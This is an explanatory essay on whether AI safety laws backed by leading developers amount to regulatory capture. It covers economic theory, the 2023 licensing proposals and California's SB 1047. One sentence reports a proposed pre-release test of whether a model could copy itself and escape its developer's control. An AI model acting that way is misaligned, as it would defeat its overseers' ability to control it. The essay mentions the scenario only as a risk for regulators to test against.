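# AI safety rules backed by leading developers: public protection or a barrier to competitors?

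## What the accusation says and how a safety rule can favour large firms

AI safety rules are laws and codes that require companies to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities and limit the risks they find, or at least to tell the public how they do so. Several of the leading developers (the few companies training the most capable models) have backed rules that apply to them, including California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety disclosure, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act.

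Critics accuse leading AI companies of pulling up the ladder by asking government for rules they can easily afford to follow, knowing that smaller competitors cannot. David Sacks made this charge against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2025, when he was White House AI adviser. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators know little about the technology, so they turn for advice to the dominant companies, which present their own internal practices as "best practices". The resulting rules, on this account, are hard for rivals with fewer resources to meet. This is usually called regulatory capture, the shaping of public rules to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Critics fear it will lead to entrenchment, a lasting advantage for established firms because new rivals find it harder to enter or grow.

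### Three claims in one

The accusation combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that leading developers want the rules for gain, that the rules raise rivals' costs, and that the rules bring little safety.

A company can back a rule purely for advantage and gain nothing, because legislators exempt its rivals or the rivals can afford to comply. A rule can also hurt small firms even if no large firm sought it for advantage. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug law requires companies to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to exit. Both had a real safety purpose. A law that only required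 developers to produce a document they all publish already would add no safety, but it would not shut anyone out either.

The hardest cases are those where the claims overlap. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of AI lobbying, quotes an expert who thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that they would avoid new spending while forcing competitors "to be operating at that level". That motive is selfish and the rule would impose costs on rivals, but the expert's account also fairly describes a safety floor, a minimum standard of safety practice that every covered developer must meet. If the rivals were not already testing their models, the rule that raises their costs also adds safety. Whether the added safety justifies the cost depends on how much the tests reduce risk and how dangerous the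 rivals' models are, not on why a company lobbied for the rule.

### Why a firm might want to be regulated

The classic theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce people, which no company can, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing.

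A cash subsidy would attract newcomers, who would take a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have suited the industry equally well, but existing refiners would have had to split it with every new refiner. Control over entry avoids this problem by limiting the number of rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938, and the federal power to insure new banks had cut entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

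Both agencies could refuse permission, so they are a close precedent for pre-approval, or licensing, in which a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. They are a weaker precedent for a transparency rule, which requires a developer to publish or report safety information but lets it release a model without permission.

Stigler also saw limits that people who quote the thesis often leave out. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Regulatory procedure also costs money. Gas sold across state lines, which needed federal review, cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, partly because of delay.

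Stigler's statistical evidence was thin. He found that in the early 1930s states allowed heavier trucks where the average railway haul was longer, and reasoned that railways on long routes had less to fear from trucks and so lobbied less against them. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report a simpler explanation. Sparsely populated states have long railway hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature concerned only with public safety might have set the same limits. They add that the theory does not fit well with later events, as the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade and imposed environmental rules that industry had fought. Their most useful objection here is that Stigler assumed, without showing it, that private and public interests conflict. A rule can serve both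 an industry and the public, at least compared with having no rule.

Bruce Yandle's theory allows for that. As a government economist in the late 1970s, Yandle reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics and to find industry grateful, but some industry representatives defended the costly rules and worried that the economists would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this through laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws on moral grounds, bootleggers support them because they remove the legal competition one day a week, and regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer. Yandle never supposed the Baptists were insincere. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has applied the story to AI and cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The analogy explains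 how such an odd coalition can win, but not whether Sunday closing reduces drunkenness or whether an AI law reduces risk.

### How raising a rival's costs pays

Salop and Scheffman (1983) explain the mechanism most clearly in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A firm that sells below cost to drive out competitors must lose money now in the hope of profit later, and because it sells more than they do, it loses money faster. Raising competitors' costs avoids these problems. The firm can raise its price or take market share at once, and it gains even if the competitors survive. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm almost nothing.

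Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones that sell at the going price. The strategy pays if, at the leader's original output, the market price rises by more than the leader's own average cost. Written out, the condition is:

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × η))

Here ΔAC is the increase in the leader's average cost and ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of serving one more unit. The leader's market share is s, ε measures how strongly customers cut back when prices rise, and η measures how strongly the rivals expand when prices rise. Everything to the right of the "less than" sign is the resulting price rise. In an invented example, the leader has 60 percent of the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the rivals' marginal cost then raises the price by $4, and the leader profits if its own average cost rises by less than $4. A near-monopolist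 has little to gain this way, because with 95 percent of the market the same $9 raises the price by only about 82 cents.

For an AI developer, writing a safety policy or hiring a compliance team is mostly a fixed cost, which does not shrink with the size of the firm. It also does not grow with each extra customer, so it leaves marginal cost unchanged and the formula does not apply. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost does its damage differently, by persuading some small firms to leave the market and others never to enter. If a safety rule costs too little to change that decision for any firm, it takes some money from small firms but the leader gains very little.

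### Rules that exclude and rules that bind nobody

So far capture has meant strict rules that keep rivals out. An industry can also capture policy by weakening rules until they bind nobody, or by preventing them altogether. One way for American companies to prevent state rules is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Wei and colleagues count both forms as capture. Under their definition, capture occurs only when industry influence produces a policy outcome against the public interest, so a company that lobbies successfully for a good rule has not captured policy.

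The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. They described lobbying for wide open-source exemptions in the EU's AI Act and for higher thresholds that would cover fewer models. Only three mentioned the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One thought developers did not yet have enough business to be worth protecting, but that reason is weaker now. The other said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most interviewees did not think US policy was captured.

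These opinions came from a small group before any of the rules in question were being enforced, so they cannot show how a law affected competition. They do show that these specialists meant something different by "capture" than people do in the public argument. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusers, since companies that would prefer no regulation have an interest in calling it captured. That suspicion is fair, but it does not make the accusation false.

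*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) returns to the older worry, arguing that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. It also describes the injustices that captured safety rules could cause and criticises several proposed remedies. Dickinson, drawing on Metcalf, gives three reasons for this potential: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. This susceptibility is a reason to inspect every safety rule closely, but not to assume the result in advance.

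*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps industry interference and government complicity, and describes large AI companies' control over regulation and the public narrative as a threat to the rule of law. This is a much larger complaint than the exclusion of rivals.

One law can show both forms. California's legislature hurried to pass its 2018 privacy act to head off a stricter ballot measure, and Dickinson says industry lobbied to shape the bill rather than kill it. The lobbying softened the act's requirements, and large firms could more easily absorb the remaining costs. (Economists have since measured how privacy rules affected competition, mainly by studying the EU's law.) Yet Dickinson, who opposes most technology-specific legislation, grants that the act meaningfully expanded users' rights.

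### What an exemption changes

Suppose a safety rule costs every covered developer $2 million a year. This figure is invented, but it illustrates why it matters so much how the rule is drafted.

| Developer's annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
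| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Without the exemption, the rule costs the smallest firm 10 percent of its revenue, which is 2,500 times the share the largest firm pays and could well decide whether the smaller company survives. If the rule applies only to firms with revenue above $500 million, the heaviest burden on any covered firm is 0.4 percent. A firm at that threshold still pays a hundred times the share that the $50 billion firm pays, but 0.4 percent is unlikely to drive any firm out of the market.

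Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford. A young company may sell almost nothing and still have investors willing to fund a billion-dollar training run, and $2 million is 0.2 percent of that. The sceptical interviewee was right about such companies, but not about a university group or a startup that trains small models, unless the rule exempts them.

An exemption based on revenue does nothing about burdens that don't appear in a compliance budget. If officials take three months to approve a model, a leading developer can keep selling its previous models while it waits. A follower developer, one whose models trail the most capable by months or more, may have only one product, which could become outdated during the wait. Legal uncertainty also affects companies below the threshold, because one that plans to grow, or to sell itself to a larger company, has to guess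 how officials will read the law later. Where officials have discretion, companies that employ lawyers and former officials have an advantage. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected a company's survival to depend on how an agency interprets "one line of law".

### What the rules attach to

Many AI rules apply to developers based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute is commonly estimated as roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rule with a compute threshold (the level above which it applies) of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover that model, but a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ would not.

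Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as the best measure then available for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it can be quantified and correlates with capability and risk. A compute threshold also spares small firms, which cannot buy that much computing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warns that a regime without such thresholds would punish startups. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects this protection to fade, because as the frontier advances, a fixed threshold that covers only the leading developers today will cover smaller firms in a few years. Ball adds that several thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most capable but gained much of their ability from further training after the main run.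 Ball would rather regulate the company than the model.

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer often cannot monitor what users do with it, and Ball notes that users can frequently remove its safeguards with very little computing power. Under a rule requiring monitoring, a closed developer may need some engineering time to comply, while an open developer may have no way to comply, whatever the size of either.

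Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, to suit it to a task. Anyone who does this is called a downstream modifier, and a rule has to divide duties between the modifier and the original developer. This division affects safety as well as fairness. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, a theoretical study, models one firm that builds a general technology and another that specialises it. In the model, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist can lead to less investment in safety than no rules. Some of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared lobbying for this kind of arrangement, which would move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that deploy them.

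The kind of duty a rule imposes matters most. Pre-approval involves delay and official discretion, so it can hold back even a rival that could easily afford the paperwork. A transparency rule typically requires a developer to publish a safety framework, which explains how it tests for and limits severe risks, and to report when something goes wrong. This imposes mainly a fixed compliance cost, a lighter burden than pre-approval, but it may also protect the public less, since a developer can publish a poor framework and release the model anyway.

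### Five questions for each rule

Arguing about "regulation" in general gets nowhere with differences this large. Five questions separate the cases:

1. Who backed it? Support from a leading developer is evidence about motive, and better evidence when it comes with a record of what the company lobbied for in private.
2. Whom does it bind? The answer lies in the thresholds and definitions, and it can change as models and companies grow.
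3. What does it add to existing safety practice? A rule that only repeats what the leaders already do may still raise the standard for other covered developers.
4. What does it cost smaller developers? Delay and uncertainty belong in the sum along with the compliance bill.
5. What followed? Developers may have left the market or changed how they test their models, and predictions made before a law passed are a poor substitute for finding out.

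## The 2023 proposals to license AI models and the first accusations

In 2023 the heads of two leading developers asked the US Senate to let officials keep AI products off the market, a power much like the one Stigler had studied in airlines. Critics answered that large companies were using fear of AI to shut out competitors. Congress created no such power that year, so nobody can measure how it would have affected competition, but both sides recorded their reasoning in detail.

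### What the developers asked for

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the first proposal at a hearing on 16 May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records him asking for a new agency that would license any AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, including one of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman wanted the scheme to cover much more powerful future systems, not the models available then.

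When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a licence, Altman said it would be easiest to set a threshold by amount of computing, but more accurate to list dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He said less capable models should be exempt so that licensing would not hold back startups, researchers and open-source projects. He thought the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against any burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

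Others at the hearing also raised the danger of regulatory capture. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, also wanted a safety review before release, but warned of rules that achieve nothing except to "keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said rules can help big companies get bigger and exclude competition. Large companies did not all want the same rules. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, saw no need for a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

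Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) did not use the word "licence", but proposed that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, would oversee this. His main concern was that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. He accepted that strict standards might substantially slow AI development, and that this might be necessary.

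Amodei was less careful than Altman about small developers. His testimony mostly concerns "new and more powerful models", but he also suggested that legislation could mandate the tests "for all models". A law with that wording would have covered student projects, though Amodei probably did not have them in mind.

Altman and Amodei both had commercial interests in the outcome. Altman told the senators he had no equity in OpenAI, which removes one personal motive, but OpenAI and its backer Microsoft still had a business to protect. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the July hearing, Amodei agrees that press reports that Google invested $300 million for at least 10 percent of Anthropic sound broadly correct. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the two professors who testified beside Amodei, also supported licensing, and neither represented a developer. A wish to keep out competitors may therefore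 explain part of the support for licensing, but probably not all of it.

### The licensing paper and its authors

The fullest case for licensing came the same month, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Such models can develop dangerous abilities that nobody expected. Their developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in public hands, and competitors often reproduce new results within a year or two. The paper proposes that government set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences.

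They described two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would work like the approval of a medicine, and developers would have to show that they met the standards before releasing a model widely. A development licence would apply earlier, because a thief could steal a model before release, or a company could use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. This licence might require strong security and a risk assessment before training began. They did not call for either licence immediately. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could impose an excessive burden, and would reserve it for the riskiest work, where other approaches looked inadequate.

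The paper also warns that regulatory capture is probably more likely where regulators know much less than the companies they oversee. It suggests independent expertise, a wide range of interests in rule-making, and "cooling off" periods before officials can take jobs in the industry. It adds that even well-informed regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and that its designers should actively combat this. For small organisations, it suggests subsidies to limit the cost of compliance.

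Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with a developer or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were among them. According to a note, authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's employer. Strikingly, people at the incumbents helped write the warning about incumbents. Their ties are a good reason to check whether the remedies for small firms would work, but they do not make the warning less accurate.

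### What the critics argued

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture. They worry that licensed companies would also gain power over later policy, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who lack expertise. They fear that chatbots could shape opinion on a massive scale, which matters more if only a few companies make them. They would rather have many academics, companies and non-profits build and evaluate the most advanced models.

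In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard objected to the concentration of power itself. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had given feedback on the licensing paper. He argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and might even roll back the gains of the Enlightenment. He saw a choice between defending society and empowering society to defend itself.

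Much of the disagreement is about whether a given ability helps defenders or attackers more. Anderljung and colleagues accept that AI tools for finding software flaws could favour defenders if defenders patch the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. In that case, restricting the tools to a few companies leaves everyone else exposed. The balance seems much less favourable in biology, Amodei's main example, because protecting a population from a new pathogen is much harder than updating software. Howard's argument is therefore stronger for software flaws than for pathogens, and a licensing regime that covers all abilities alike would not account for this difference.

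The best-known accuser was Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the Google Brain research team. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review*, as Business Insider reported, that the biggest technology companies were promoting the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" in the hope of triggering strict regulation. In a fuller version from OODA Loop, Ng says that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, and that fear of extinction had become a weapon for their lobbyists.

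Ng's own writing is more measured. *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a newsletter letter from that November, sets out Ng's message for two international meetings that week: governments should not outlaw open-source software or stifle its development. The version in *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI, Actors Reach Accord on AI* (2023) describes a different group that wanted to slow open source, people in the United States who feared that foreign adversaries would use it for military or economic advantage. Ng shared the fear but thought slowing open source would sacrifice too much progress. In Ng's experience, senior officials seldom took extinction seriously and worried more about disinformation.

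That last observation weakens the accusation somewhat, since a scare that officials dismiss is not much use for lobbying. The largest companies did not all spread it, either. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed the idea in an interview that June. Ng's point about interests holds up better. Free models compete with paid ones, so a company that sells access to its models gains if the law restricts free ones, whether or not its chief executive sincerely fears extinction.

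The critics also had interests at stake. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), Ng co-founded DeepLearning.AI and Coursera, which offer online courses, and had been chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese technology company Baidu. A business that teaches people to build AI does better when they have models to build with. Howard's fast.ai also depends on wide access to the technology. These interests don't prove the critics wrong, just as Google's investment doesn't prove Amodei wrong.

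### How approval would work

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a procedure for licensing AI models, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a high computing threshold.

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It submits details of the model, a timeline and an estimate of how the model's abilities will progress, and the regulator verifies the agreed security measures.
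2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for legal release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of release and the safety measures the developer must maintain afterwards.

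The case for these proposals rests on industries where a warning label is not enough. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A transparency rule might have let a chemist notice that nobody had tested for toxicity, but only if the chemist had read the company's disclosure before the medicine shipped. Certification has also coincided with a strong safety record in American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year.

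### Where approval hurts a newcomer

Under a transparency rule, a company can publish its report and release its model the same day. Under an approval rule, it must wait for a decision, and the wait can grow. Congress gave the drug regulator 60 days to reject a new medicine in 1938 and extended that to 180 days in 1962. A hypothetical AI startup that spends $20 million a month on salaries and computing would spend about $120 million during a 180-day review, more than the roughly $100 million it cost to train the most capable models of 2024. Unlike the leading developers, the startup would have no earlier model to sell while it waited. *Certified Safe* proposes doing part of the review during training to shorten the final wait.

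However, if the two sides settle the requirements for release during training, the developer commits a large sum before it knows exactly what it must prove. Investors in a first product may refuse that risk. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, point out that broad principles give developers less certainty than specific rules do. They still recommend starting with principles, partly because they assume frontier developers can handle the uncertainty. That is plausible for Google but much less so for a company on its first round of funding. Schuett and colleagues concede that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer more specific rules.

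Specific rules can also exclude newcomers by writing the leaders' methods into law. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training. In 2023 Anthropic was promoting a different technique, constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. A law requiring human feedback could have forced even a leading developer to change its training, and a small company with an unusual method would have had less chance of getting the law amended.

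The leading developers were also well placed to shape the tests. Anderljung and colleagues expected developers, working with academics and civil society, to try out safety practices that could later become standards and then legal requirements. The day after Amodei's testimony, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body to promote safety and best practices (Glenn, 2023, *The need for AGI regulation*). Those companies knew the most about testing such models, so leaving them out would have been foolish. But a regulator that adopts their tests will find their models the easiest to assess. Standardised tests that are cheap to run would help newcomers. Anderljung and colleagues called for them, but in 2023 most tests of dangerous abilities were still improvised for each model.

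Requiring approval is hardest to reconcile with open-weight models. Altman and Marcus both wanted an agency that could act after release, by withdrawing a licence or recalling a product. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can switch off weights that others have downloaded. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A regulator that cannot correct a mistake has good reason to demand more proof before approving an open model, or to refuse. *Certified Safe* also calls for safety measures that continue after release, which the developer of an open model cannot guarantee. Such a regime could therefore favour companies that sell access to closed models, even if no official intended it. Better drafting alone cannot remove this conflict, because the risk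 that justifies the caution is real.

*Certified Safe* counts regulatory overhead among five major challenges for approval. It recommends research into ways to reduce the overhead, and into a better criterion than training compute for exempting safe models from the process. It also calls for strict security over the regulator's information and staff, partly to protect competition, since a newcomer would have to show its methods to an agency that also deals with its rivals. A regulator could set up this security from the start, but the other two remedies still needed research, and a small applicant would have had to manage without them.

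### Would only very large training runs need a licence?

Supporters answered most of these objections by arguing that licensing would apply only to the largest training runs, and that any developer able to pay for one could also pay to comply. In 2024 this was largely right about direct costs. A hypothetical compliance bill of $5 million would have added 5 percent to a $100 million training run. *Certified Safe* reported that training budgets were doubling every nine months and, on that trend, would reach $1 billion for a single model by 2027. A university laboratory or an ordinary startup would have been far below the threshold.

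The answer gets weaker with time because, as Ball warned, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms. Amodei himself estimated in his testimony that chip speed doubles every one to two years, and that better algorithms roughly double what developers get from the same computing each year. On his chip estimate, if faster chips cost no more than the old ones, the computing for a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $12 million to $35 million three years later.

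Raising the threshold as costs fall would spare smaller companies, but it would also exempt models that were dangerous enough to need a licence in 2023. Altman's preferred threshold, based on what a model can do, would still cover those models but make the problem worse for small firms. On the same figures, with better algorithms included, a company could match the abilities of the $100 million model for roughly $2 million to $4 million. If those abilities include help with biological weapons, the cheaper model is just as dangerous, but the developer who needs the licence may now be a small one.

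The exemption would protect small developers as long as dangerous abilities remained expensive. After that, a legislature would have to choose between sparing small firms and covering every dangerous model. Altman partly acknowledged this at the May hearing when he said that small developers would still need to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm. The exemption also would not help a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders, because its first serious model would already be above the threshold. That kind of company is the most likely to take customers from the leaders.

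### From permission to disclosure

American policy moved towards disclosure by the end of 2023. In July seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including some safety testing. Late in the year President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report on systems more advanced than any then in existence, but did not require them to get permission. As *Certified Safe* noted in 2024, any company in the United States could still legally train a model of any size.

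The proponents' reservations about licensing help explain the change. Amodei had told the Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that developers could not easily discover all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing it widely. Tests done before release, as a condition of a licence, can miss such behaviour. Anderljung and colleagues feared that premature rules would lock in immature practices, and asked governments to keep the burden on developers with fewer resources as low as possible. They thought governments could already encourage standards and consider reporting requirements, but should wait for evidence of greater danger before requiring licences.

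By 2024 Schuett and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the licensing paper, were recommending that governments start with high-level safety principles, closely monitor how developers apply them and urgently build expertise. They reasoned that regulators knew too little to write detailed requirements but could judge whether a company's practices were adequate. Even *Certified Safe*, which supported an eventual approval requirement, called for better tests and clear conditions for release first.

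These arguments are mostly about timing. They gave governments a reason to start with reports, from which officials would also learn what a sensible test looks like. But few of the proponents had rejected licensing in principle, and in 2026 leading developers again proposed powers to block a release.

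## California's SB 1047 and the claims that it would harm startups and open-source AI

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which went much further than requiring disclosure but did not require a licence. It would have made the developers of the largest AI models test them for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although critics had accused large AI companies of wanting laws like this. Much of the campaign against the bill concerned its effect on startups and open-source projects.

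Legislators amended the bill at least nine times, according to the dates on its April text and in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). A claim that was accurate in April could therefore be wrong by September, and the two sides often argued about different versions.

### What the final bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A model with a trillion parameters would pass 10²⁶ FLOP if trained on about 17 trillion tokens. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that much computing, so the bill mainly concerned the next generation. A company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as the developer of a new covered model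 if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million on the computing.

Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for and prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and harms of similar gravity. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess it and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. The developer would also have to report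 any safety incident within 72 hours.

The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the first fine could not exceed $10 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages, which the bill did not cap.

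Wiener said the bill only turned promises into law, since the largest developers had already told the White House they would test their models. The Assembly committee agreed that the risk assessments broadly matched what the companies claimed to do. But nobody could fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise, and the bill's yearly audit and ban on releasing dangerous models went beyond what companies already did.

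| | April 2024 | After the June amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or enough computing to match the performance of such a model in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million |
| Fine-tuning that made someone a developer | No set level | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and over $10 million |
| Yearly statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
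| Shutdown duty | All copies in "a person's" custody | "A covered model", plus modified or copied versions the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |
| Standard for preventing harm | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

### Whether the bill covered startups

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter against the bill in June 2024. More than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that Y Combinator's head of public policy called it the voice of "Little Tech". About half of the companies Y Combinator supported were by then working on AI.

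Small companies had good reason to worry about the April text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It set no minimum training cost, and it covered any model trained with enough computing to match what 10²⁶ FLOP could achieve in 2024. As algorithms improved, the bill would have covered cheaper models every year. If the same computing achieves twice as much each year, as Amodei had estimated, a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP would reach the 2024 standard after three years. If chips also became cheaper, the bill could eventually have covered companies that spent only a few million dollars on training.

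By early June, before Y Combinator sent its letter, Wiener had removed the performance test and added the $100 million floor. Y Combinator still warned that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", such as a search algorithm. That was false, because no such software is trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the bill's compute threshold.

The cost floor also meant that the bill could cover too few models over time, whereas fixed compute thresholds usually come to cover too many. A model had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds, so as chips got cheaper, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would eventually cost less than $100 million and no longer be covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognized that such a model might still be dangerous. Officials could change the FLOP threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could lower the dollar amount.

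The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) still maintained that the bill applied to startups. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) argued that training costs at even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed this threshold", citing the many that had raised well over $100 million from investors. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay salaries and usually trains more than one model.

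a16z also pointed out that the fine-tuning test had no cost floor, which was true until later that month. It added that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But those figures were for training whole models from scratch, while the test applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. At the price implied by the main threshold, $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, fine-tuning on that scale would have cost about $30 million. a16z's broadest claim, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, was wrong too. The duties fell on developers, and since June the bill had defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold.

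Wiener overstated the opposite case when he wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". The bill had no exemption for young companies or those with little revenue, so a well-funded startup that trained a model costing more than $100 million would have had the same duties as Google. a16z feared that startups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers, while large companies already employed plenty of lawyers. This fairly describes a fixed compliance cost, but an extra $1 million in legal fees would equal at most 1 percent of the computing cost of any covered model.

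Even after all its amendments, the bill could have harmed startups indirectly. Many startups build products on other companies' models, and a16z warned that they could suddenly lose access if the attorney general had a model shut down. The August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies, but a court could still have ordered a developer to stop offering a model. Startups would also have been harmed if Meta had stopped releasing its best models for free. How many would have been affected is unknown, because Meta and the courts never had to make those decisions.

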